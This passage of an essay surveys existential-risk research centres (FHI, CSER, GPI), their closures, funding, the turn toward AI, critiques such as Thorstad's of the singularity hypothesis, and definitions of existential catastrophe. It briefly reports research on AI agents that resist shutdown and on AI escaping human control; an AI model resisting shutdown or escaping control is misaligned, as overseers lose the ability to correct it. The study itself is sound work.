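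In January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, because he had learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to release it. He had sent it to an online transhumanist group when he was 23, and in it he gave the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people as an example of the blunt style he liked. He said he thought the claim was true, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. In 2023 he apologised and repudiated the email, but he also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, and some of Bostrom's colleagues disapproved of the apology. The university suspended him and forbade him to contact his staff. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him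 a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

The freeze began more than two years before Bostrom published the email, so the email can't have started the trouble, though it may have made FHI harder to save. Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure, and according to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted him. The senior staff had meanwhile considered moving to an Oxford college or the physics faculty, or leaving the university, but they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name.

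Nearly all the detailed testimony comes from people who worked at FHI. The chair of the faculty declined to talk to Ough, and the university answered his questions by repeating its statement. Ough discloses that *Asterisk*, the magazine that published his article, receives money from Open Philanthropy. The dates of the freeze and the closure are well established, but most of what is known about the faculty's motives comes from the people it was in dispute with.

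### GPI closes without an explanation

For a while, GPI looked like good evidence that FHI had caused its own troubles. GPI was in the same faculty and building, took money from the same donor, and did not seem to have the same difficulty hiring. Ough describes it as "less zany" than FHI and "more academically legible", meaning that its papers looked like what a philosophy or economics department expects.

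The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) nevertheless closed at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason in its closing notice, but said that other researchers would continue many lines of its research. Open Philanthropy had sent some of its money for GPI's operating costs through Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), a charity that hosted many effective altruist projects. The charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) mentions the closure but does not explain it either.

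In November 2023 the charity's trustees decided to turn all the projects it hosted into independent organisations, and they expect to wind the charity down. GPI was part of Oxford, not one of the charity's projects, and neither document links its closure to the trustees' decision. There is no public sign of a dispute like FHI's. It is unclear whether the university, the donor or the institute's own staff decided to close GPI.

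### Cambridge keeps its centre

In November 2023, while Oxford's philosophy faculty was preparing to let FHI's contracts run out, Cambridge made CSER part of a larger institute. The university's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* announced the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which brought together CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose researchers build AI systems. The new institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, and it planned to offer new master's and doctoral programmes.

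Teaching may partly explain why CSER has had an easier time than FHI. FHI's researchers did not have to teach, while CSER now has students on a master's degree, which any university knows how to value. But Cambridge has not said that it keeps the centre for this reason, and the merger came before the degree.

CSER's leadership has been less settled. The Future of Life Institute says its support let the centre offer its next director a five-year post, and that CSER could not otherwise have recruited someone of the same calibre. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became director in July 2023. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, S. M. Amadae took over in March 2025, less than two years into the five-year post. Cambridge does not appear to have explained the change publicly.

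The appointment is a useful test of donor influence because the Future of Life Institute is best known for its work on AI. Connelly was not an AI specialist. He told the University of Cambridge that he thought nuclear war was closer than at any time since the Cold War, and he was planning a history of the end of the world with parts on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and apocalyptic movements. The planned parts did not include AI, although he saw lessons for it in the secrecy around early nuclear weapons. Amadae is not mainly an AI researcher either. The donor made it possible to hire a director, but there is no sign that it steered the choice towards an AI specialist.

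### Where the people and the work went

FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left Oxford in 2021, before the institute closed, and then operated under the legal umbrella of Effective Ventures. It became fully independent on 15 November 2024, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK).

Forethought, another of the charity's projects, became independent on 28 February 2025, five months before GPI closed. It previously studied how to use scarce resources to improve the world as much as possible, which was close to GPI's own question. William MacAskill has worked at both, though Forethought is not formally GPI's successor. Forethought now studies the transition to a world with very advanced AI. It hired three people in the eight months before it left the charity.

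Bostrom developed macrostrategy as a subject at FHI and has since founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, an independent non-profit. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, FHI's first funder, which now supports his work on AI governance. Other former staff now work in government, think tanks and AI companies. Jan Leike, for example, helped to develop a method of training AI systems on human judgements of their answers, later led alignment research at OpenAI, and then moved to Anthropic.

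Outside a university, these groups can hire without going through a faculty appointment panel. At FHI, such panels made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. Sandberg says their insistence on conventional academic careers also kept out some candidates from under-represented groups. But a group that leaves a university loses the university's name and regular income, and may rely more on a few donors. Effective Ventures still depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding in 2025 and listed the loss of major donors among its main risks.

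The field had already lost a donor suddenly. In the summer of 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was planning to give large sums to longtermist work. Ough describes FHI staff and their neighbours travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where he was based. His businesses collapsed that autumn amid fraud, which damaged the reputation of effective altruism and with it that of FHI.

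### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

The best-known criticism of how the field chooses its questions came from two of its own researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER. In *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), they write that studying potential global catastrophes is vital, but that the existing methods are not yet fit for the purpose and may even increase the danger.

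Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the *techno-utopian approach*, which combines utilitarianism, transhumanism and longtermism. In a 2024 reprint, they say that this approach dominates the field and defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of future value instead of by human extinction. If ten billion people lived comfortably on Earth for a million years but never settled other planets or altered their own biology, a transhumanist might count this as a permanent loss of potential, and so as an existential catastrophe. Most people would think that future had gone well. Cremer and Kemp call it undemocratic for researchers who say they speak for humanity to use a standard that most of humanity does not share. They add that the approach fits the interests of elites who are helping to cause the risks.

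They also worry that, to prevent a catastrophe, people who believe the whole future is at stake may accept emergency measures they would otherwise rule out. Worldwide surveillance, for example, might stop a lone terrorist, but it would also be very useful to a dictator. If a small group with similar values decides which dangers justify such measures, it may include nobody who would point out the dangers of the measures themselves.

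The group appears to have been small and close. Bostrom and Sandberg had belonged to the same transhumanist mailing list before FHI existed, and later lived in the same house. FHI's administrator became the first executive director of CSER. From 2021 FHI shared its building with GPI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most authors in the wider literature are men, and most work in the United States or Britain. People with so much in common are more likely to overlook the same things, though this does not show that their conclusions are wrong.

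A defender of the field could reply that Cremer and Kemp describe the research of the 2000s better than that of the 2020s. In Beard and Torres's history, the field's second and third waves no longer depended on transhumanism. CSER employed Kemp and many others who did not fit the techno-utopian description, and SJ Beard, also of CSER, co-edited the anthology that reprinted the criticism. This reply is only partly fair, because longtermists were still numerous in the field by Beard and Torres's account.

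Another reply is that the case for preventing catastrophes does not need the values that Cremer and Kemp reject. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which the Global Priorities Institute lists among its publications, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of present citizens, already justifies much more spending on prevention. They agree with the critics that a democratic government could not base its policy on strong longtermism, because this would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. If they are right, governments can act on much of the field's practical advice without accepting its philosophy. The definition of existential risk would still matter when researchers decide what to study, which was Cremer and Kemp's main concern.

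### How much do the donors decide?

The clearest documented cases of money changing what researchers worked on come from FHI's poorer years, when it took on projects for the European Union and Amlin, neither of which belonged to effective altruism. Later, large unrestricted grants left the staff much freer to choose what to work on.

According to Ough, Open Philanthropy once intervened directly in a centre's affairs, after FHI asked it to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. The request concerned administration, not research, and FHI staff said the university took it badly. Open Philanthropy's funding did not stop GPI from publishing criticism of longtermism, such as David Thorstad's.

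A donor's choice of which centres to fund is a less visible influence and harder to rule out. If a donor never commented on papers but gave only to centres that already thought AI was the greatest danger, after ten years those centres would have trained more students and published more papers than the others. The literature would have changed even if no researcher had changed their mind. Sandberg praises Open Philanthropy as a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission", which is a good reason for a researcher to welcome its money, and also an example of how such selection could work.

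Researchers may also censor themselves. When Cremer and Kemp released their paper, they reported that senior scholars had privately warned them they could lose funding for criticising leading effective altruists. They said they did not know whether this fear was justified, but even a mistaken fear could keep a junior researcher on a short contract from writing a critical paper. Short contracts are common in the field. FHI usually offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg thinks this selected for people who loved the work, but it could equally have selected for people who agreed with the director.

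Published grant records aren't enough to establish how funders shape research agendas, because they list the projects that donors supported but not the applications donors rejected or the proposals researchers decided not to submit.

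## How far have the agendas moved toward AI?

Researchers at the centres describe a turn to artificial intelligence, but the published literature does not show one. Sandberg dates FHI's "pivot towards AI as a primary research topic" to 2011, and in 2024 GPI called AI "a new focus area". Yet Jehn and colleagues found that the share of papers on each subject stayed fairly similar from 2010 to July 2024, when their data end. Apart from the pandemic papers of 2020 and the new work on food supply, the main change they noticed was a steady fall in the share of papers on governance.

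In most years, about a quarter of the documents found by Jehn and colleagues were on AI, which means two or three in 2010 but almost 40 in 2023. Researchers wrote far more about AI over that period, but also far more about most other dangers. AI was a large subject from the start. Papers on AI and papers on the field's foundations cite many of the same works, probably because many early scholars were particularly interested in advanced AI, according to Jehn and colleagues. Their search missed most technical AI research.

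A field-wide average can obscure differences between centres. FHI turned to AI early, GPI did so late, and CSER has kept a broad agenda while its university opened other centres for AI.

### FHI from 2011

AI was one of several topics at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The institute held its first conference specifically on AI in January 2011. Participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Demis Hassabis gave a talk on behalf of DeepMind, then a new AI company. In 2011 and 2012, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety, which means designing AI systems that do not cause unintended harm.

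The shift toward AI came before *Superintelligence* was published in 2014 and before the large AI grants of 2015, so those grants can't have started it. However, the Oxford Martin School made the shift easier in 2011 by agreeing to pay for research on future technology. Sandberg's explanation is that the risks from systems much more intelligent than people, especially systems able to improve themselves, proved on closer inspection to be deeper and wider than Bostrom had expected.

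Many people who built AI systems doubted there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences. They also came to think that a technical solution would not be enough, because a company or government in a hurry might not use it. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up a programme on AI governance, the study of the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people develop and use AI. That team left Oxford in 2021 as GovAI, so for FHI's last three years much of the AI research it had started took place elsewhere.

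By the time the university froze hiring in 2020, AI had grown from one of FHI's several concerns into its largest field of work. The institute still worked on its other subjects, including biosafety.

### Cambridge builds next door

Cambridge added AI research mostly in other centres rather than shifting CSER's agenda to AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has worked on AI since it opened in 2016, and CSER is the only one of the three centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity that is not devoted to AI. The institute as a whole has therefore moved a long way toward AI, though CSER itself shows little sign of it.

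CSER's own researchers have worked on AI for years. In February 2018, they and colleagues from FHI, the AI company OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its 26 authors considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI over roughly the next five years, for example to automate hacking, attack people with drones or produce convincing propaganda. None of these uses requires AI that is more intelligent than the people using it. The report's advice was mostly about security, such as thinking through possible misuse before publishing research, and had little in common with Bostrom's worry about a system that escapes human control.

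In 2025 and 2026, AI remained one of several subjects at CSER, as the programme of its 2026 conference showed. The director, S. M. Amadae, is interested in how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. On that view, AI matters partly because it could make a nuclear crisis or a pandemic harder to manage, so a paper on AI may also be about nuclear or pandemic risk.

### GPI's late change

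GPI's turn toward AI is the easiest to follow because the institute published several research agendas over the years. In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves and MacAskill (2017) mentioned AI mainly as something that effective altruists already cared about. They asked whether the movement was right to prioritise the problems it did at the time, which were global health, farm animals and existential risk, "with a particular focus on AI". They also welcomed papers defending or criticising beliefs that were common in the movement but that nobody had argued for rigorously.

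Two years later, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) made longtermism the focus of *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* and expected to keep that focus for at least two more years. They gave AI no section of its own and mentioned it in passing, for instance alongside nuclear accidents and engineered pandemics as a danger that economic growth might make worse.

One of the four parts of the Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) is about AI. It takes up seven of the 45 pages of research questions, compared with twelve for the long-term future. About four more pages, in the part on minds, deal with *digital minds*, meaning AI systems or other programs that might be conscious or otherwise deserve moral concern. The agenda kept all the older subjects. The institute explained on releasing it that it had just split its joint agenda into separate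 ones for philosophy, economics and psychology, so the 2019 and 2024 documents are not exactly alike.

The publications of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) are a better test of what its researchers did than its agendas, which state what it intended to study. GPI never published a breakdown by subject, so the figures in the table come from a hand count of the list it left on its website. The list includes some papers by affiliates and outside scholars. The second column covers everything under the list's headings for AI and digital minds, and counts a paper that appears twice only once.

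| Date given in GPI's list | AI and digital minds | All works (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 or earlier | 0 | 23 |
| 2022 | 1 | 22 |
| 2023 | 1 | 22 |
| 2024 | 17 | 57 |
| 2025 | 12 | 33 |
| Forthcoming or undated | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 34 | 166 |

About 3% of the listed works up to 2023 were on AI or digital minds, compared with about a third in 2024 and 2025. The real change was probably more gradual, because the list dates each paper by its latest version, which often appeared years after the first draft. David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, for example, is listed under 2024, but GPI's agenda cites a 2022 version. But publication delays affected papers on every subject, so they can't easily explain why AI's share rose so much.

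Nearly half of the 34 works are under headings about digital minds. Many of these are about whether AI systems could be conscious, how people would react if they seemed to be, and what people would then owe them. The others are closer to what FHI meant by AI risk. Four of them, by Elliott Thornley and various co-authors, are about how to design an AI agent that will not resist being shut down, a question GPI's decision theorists were well prepared to study. The institute's new interest in AI was therefore partly in dangers *to* AI systems, a topic that a count of papers on existential risk would mostly leave out.

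Jehn and colleagues ran their search too early to pick up much of this change.

### The student programmes

In 2023 the *Washington Post* ran an article headlined "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to this kind of criticism, CSER's co-founder Huw Price quotes the article's complaint that people worried about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

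The official programmes cover more than AI. Stanford's symposium and Chicago's summer fellowship also deal with nuclear and biological dangers, and Cambridge's master's degree is in global risk generally. But a list of topics doesn't show how many students chose each one, and most applicants may want to work on AI while the organisers keep the programme varied. Student demand may well be pushing the centres toward AI, but there is little public evidence either way.

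### Why put AI first?

GPI moved toward AI mainly because of the scale and speed of the change that AI might bring. It wrote in its 2024 agenda that AI would plausibly be one of the defining technologies of the century, and that some people expect it to transform the world within decades, at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. If they are right, research on AI that arrives in thirty years will be too late, while research on the ethics of very large populations can wait that long.

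This argument doesn't require longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute's separate, undated agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, describes the institute's AI work as "complementary to our work on longtermism but not reliant on it". Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention rests on ordinary cost-benefit analysis and applies to AI too. But how much a government should pay depends on the probability of a disaster, and estimates of that probability differ widely. Longtermists have a further reason to care about AI, because it might keep a society's values or rulers in place for a very long time.

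FHI's researchers looked for neglected subjects, and in 2011 AI risk was one of them. By 2021, AI governance was established enough to support a separate organisation. A centre that wants to work on AI and still choose neglected subjects has to find the parts of AI that others are missing. GPI's papers on digital minds are a plausible example, since AI companies have less commercial reason to study whether their products suffer than to study how well they work.

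Funding has also pushed the agendas toward AI, though it explains some cases better than others. The Leverhulme Centre exists because of a grant for work on AI. But FHI had turned to AI before it received its large AI grants, and the published notices of GPI's grants do not list AI research as a condition.

The main argument for a mixed agenda, made by Daniel Holz at Chicago, is that the dangers are connected. Someone who knew only about AI would struggle to judge how it might affect the control of nuclear weapons. Another argument is that work on food supplies or pandemics will still have been useful if advanced AI arrives later than its researchers expect or turns out to be easier to control.

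GPI never adopted a common view. Its staff disagreed about which research areas were most promising, and it said in its AI agenda that it was just as interested in careful arguments against the supposed risks as in arguments for them. One of its philosophers had already written an argument against the risks.

### Thorstad against the singularity hypothesis

The fear that AI could quickly go from useful to uncontrollable often rests on the *singularity hypothesis*. Suppose people build an AI system slightly better than they are at designing AI systems. It designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until the latest system is vastly more intelligent than any human. This process is also called an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea in an influential 2010 paper, and Bostrom developed a version of it in *Superintelligence*.

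Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the hypothesis depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported. It requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, which few things have ever done, so he thinks it needs unusually strong evidence. He then gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down:

- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.
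- A process with several necessary steps can go no faster than its slowest step. An AI system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to deliver chips.
- Chips, energy and materials have physical limits.
- Large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller increases in performance. In chess, for example, programs have needed repeated doublings of computing power to keep gaining rating points at a steady rate.

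He also examines the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom and concludes that neither overcomes these doubts. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) groups him with other sceptics who think the premises about growth have too little support. It also cites a separate worry from critics of self-improvement, that it is hard to tell whether a change has made a system better.

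*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) helps to show what Thorstad's argument would need to establish. It contains a theorem about growth that comes in steps, such as successive generations of AI systems. Let Tₙ be the time that generation n takes and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Ability shoots up to infinity by a fixed date, a true mathematical singularity, if and only if both of these hold:

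T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

Suppose the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2. If each one adds the same amount of ability, there is a singularity at the end of the second year. Real machines can't become infinitely intelligent, so the theorem describes where the equations lead and is not a forecast.

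Thorstad's point about slow steps corresponds to the first condition. If every generation takes at least a week, because someone has to train and test the new system, then infinitely many generations would take infinite time, and there can be no singularity, however much each generation adds. But that would not reassure anyone worried about losing control, because ability that doubled every month would still be about 4,000 times greater after a year.

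His point about harder ideas corresponds to the second condition, and it isn't decisive by itself either. In one of the paper's examples, each generation adds less than the last, in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The gains shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. If the generation times shrink even slightly faster than the gains, the result is a singularity. If the gains halve each time, their sum never exceeds twice the first gain, and progress levels off. Diminishing returns can therefore lead to an explosion or a plateau, depending on how quickly the gains and the generation times shrink.

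Both speeds are partly matters of fact, and evidence about how much AI systems accelerate AI research bears directly on them. Thorstad published the first version of his paper in 2022, so readers should check his examples against what has happened since. His point about the burden of proof depends less on the date, because someone who claims that growth will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude still has to explain why the usual obstacles won't stop it.

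Even if Thorstad's argument fully succeeded, it would remove only one route to catastrophe, an intelligence explosion. The misuse that the 2018 report described could happen without one. So could a slow accumulation of smaller harms, or an AI-enabled dictatorship, which is on GPI's list of possible catastrophes. His argument would weaken the claim that AI deserves priority because a sudden leap could leave no time to respond.

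### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object more to the research's effect on public debate than to its science. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", such as biased decisions and misinformation. Price answered in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His argument supports discussing extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the discussion draws attention away from other problems.

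*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses one version of this objection, in which talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and so draws attention away from the harm AI does now. The paper offers a simpler explanation for why investment and alarm rose together: the release of ChatGPT caused a rush of investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the alarm did attract investment, a critic would still have to show that the investment made people neglect present harms.

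Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the public gets distracted. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 more Americans in June, balancing each sample for gender and political ideology.

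Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: existential risks from AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how they were written. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

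If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should care less about immediate harms afterwards. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines in scale points, compared with reading nothing. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
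|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
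| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's worry about existential harm by about a quarter of a point out of five. Of the seven results on immediate harm, six are positive, but only one of those is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh, from May, is negative. Readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the critics would predict, though the result just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment with a larger sample, partly to check their earlier findings, and the effect did not reappear. In June, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

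These results are good evidence against the idea that alarming headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage, because each participant read five headlines once. They are also harder to apply to institutions, because a funder can't give the same million pounds to two projects, whereas a person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

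A research centre faces the same difficulty. When a centre with a few dozen staff creates a post on AI, it usually gives up a post on something else, though the lost post may be on volcanoes or population ethics rather than the present harms of AI. Some projects avoid the choice. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of AI systems already in use could worsen other existential risks. If so, reducing present harms would also lower the risk of catastrophe.

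## Which catastrophes count as existential?

An AI system that killed everyone would cause an existential catastrophe on any of the usual definitions, but an AI-enabled dictatorship, which might kill hardly anyone, would count on only some of them. The choice of definition also matters outside philosophy, because it affects what a research centre studies, and the United States has written one definition into law.

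### Extinction

The simplest definition covers only human extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a short FHI report, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) like this definition because everyone understands it. They recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what a speaker means.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so a definition based on extinction has to specify *premature* extinction. It also wouldn't be a disaster in itself if people's descendants evolved into another species, or if they were living well on other planets when Earth became uninhabitable. Greaves therefore settles on the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient (able to feel) life that originated on Earth.

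In some cases extinction still seems to be the wrong event to label as the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and prevents any rebellion through mass surveillance. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins farming for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe was the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage came when the regime took over, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity sooner or later.

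Greaves adds two cases: a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, and climate change so extreme that it permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, even if it doesn't make extinction more likely.

### Bostrom's grid

To define existential risk, Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and intensity, meaning how severely they would affect them.

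| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's "terminal" outcomes include some that people survive. He counted a life sentence in prison as terminal for the prisoner, because it takes away the kind of life that person hoped to lead. By analogy, humanity could suffer a terminal outcome while billions of people were still alive.

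This first grid had no place for time. In the version that Bostrom published with Milan Ćirković in 2008, an existential risk was "transgenerational" in scope. Torres (2015) explains in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that this meant it would affect all the generations that could ever exist as well as people now alive. But a single scale that runs from one person to all generations mixes up space and time. An inherited disease, for example, can harm only one family but do so for centuries. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) proposed treating the two separately.

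By 2013 Bostrom had also divided existential catastrophes into four classes. He based the classes on *technological maturity*, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, for example in an engineered pandemic.
- Permanent stagnation: people survive but never reach technological maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and can't recover.
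- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity but uses it to create a world that is bad and that nobody can put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then destroys them, perhaps in a war.

These classes help explain why critics such as Cremer and Kemp associate the definition with transhumanism. Their example of ten billion people living comfortably on Earth would seem to count as permanent stagnation if those people never developed most of the technology available to them.

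Other critics have objected to how the grid treats genocide, which it classes as terminal but only local. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, people who commit genocide are trying to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human. The chapter presents this as a permanent constraint on humanity's potential, and so as fitting Bostrom's own definition. A defender could answer that the loss must be drastic for humanity as a whole, and that humanity has survived many genocides with most of its prospects intact. Someone who thinks the variety of human cultures is a large part of what makes the future worth having might not accept that answer, because it treats one people's future as a fraction of a total.

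### From potential to expected value

Bostrom's 2002 definition included lost potential, and in 2013 he specified that he meant potential "for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord's definition doesn't mention extinction because a species that has died out has no potential left.

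Neither wording makes it clear whether a global dictatorship that people have a slight chance of escaping counts as an existential catastrophe. If it does and they escape, the loss wasn't permanent, but if it doesn't, the term leaves out the sort of event that researchers want to prevent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the problem arises because an event can remove most of humanity's potential and leave some.

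Greaves tests several meanings of "potential". If it means the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship may destroy none of it, because if the dictator's opponents have a 1% chance of winning, the best possible future may be as good as it was before the takeover. Potential could also mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity always chose the best course of action. This definition fails too, because many of the feared catastrophes, including dictatorship, would happen only if people chose badly. The remaining option is to take account of how likely each future is, and Greaves argues that potential is then the same as expected value.

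Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large share of the future's expected value. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation and life under the dictatorship is no better than extinction, which is worth 0. If the takeover leaves a 1% chance of a full escape, it lowers the expected value from 100 to 1. This 99% loss makes the takeover an existential catastrophe even if people later escape.

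If they do escape, the expected value rises from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large gain like this an *existential eucatastrophe*, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They think the origin of life was probably an earlier eucatastrophe.

If an uprising fails instead and the last hope disappears, the expected value drops from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this a second existential catastrophe, because humanity has lost most of the expected value it had left. The second loss is only about a hundredth of the size of the first in this example, so a definition based on fractions doesn't rank catastrophes by how much expected value is lost.

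### Greaves's refinements

Greaves also prefers a definition based on expected value. With her notation simplified, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

Here E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is what it would be if C happened, and E(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The bracket on the right is therefore the expected value that would be lost through such an extinction. The number α is the fraction of that loss that counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. In the example above, a dictatorship with a 30% chance of escape would lower the expected value by 70%, so it would count as existential at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold.

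E(C) is hard to define. In a case Greaves calls "secret lock-in", dictators take over the world and have AI technology that makes their regime permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else hopes to overthrow the regime until they find out that it is permanent, and then they expect a much worse future. If E(C) is what people should expect once they learn that C has happened, this discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and that the discovery only revealed it.

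Greaves uses *counterfactual imaging*, an operation from decision theory, to distinguish events that cause a loss from events that only reveal it. This means taking every possible situation in which the discovery doesn't happen and asking what would follow if it did, with everything earlier unchanged. A permanent regime stays permanent, and if people could have overthrown the regime, they still can, and their "discovery" was a mistake. The takeover is a catastrophe because it causes the loss, but the discovery isn't, because it doesn't change how likely the regime is to last.

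The formula also needs probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective ones in mind. President Kennedy seems to have meant something like an objective probability when he put the chance of all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the chance at the level of particles was always either 0 or 1. Kennedy's figure makes sense only at a higher level of description, such as politics or psychology, and it isn't obvious which level to choose.

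Greaves leans towards *evidential* probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports each possibility. But these have a drawback too. If a permanent dictatorship had begun in 2010 and everyone knew it, the evidence in 2023 would already include the takeover, so adding it again would not lower the expected value of the future. She proposes judging an event by the evidence from before it happened.

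Greaves thinks it would also be reasonable to avoid probabilities and judge events by the losses they actually cause. But nobody could then be sure that a takeover was an existential catastrophe until they knew how long the regime would last. Some trivial acts would count as well. If you help someone across the road, you slightly change when they get home and perhaps which children are later born, and a century later one of those children's descendants might become a permanent dictator. Greaves finds it a little strange to call such an act an existential catastrophe, but she doesn't think doing so is harmful.

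Her last refinement is that the loss must be permanent. She imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all suffer terribly and leave no descendants, after which life returns to normal. The total loss could be as great as that from extinction, but it would be over by 2200. She admits the case is unrealistic. The requirement is meant to keep attention on losses that extend over the whole future.

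### What makes a catastrophe global?

Definitions of global catastrophic risk measure the harm done, usually to people alive at the time.

Some authors set a minimum number of deaths for a global catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani use a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today, and others have used a quarter, or about two billion. A disaster that killed 15% of people would be a global catastrophe under the first threshold but not the second.

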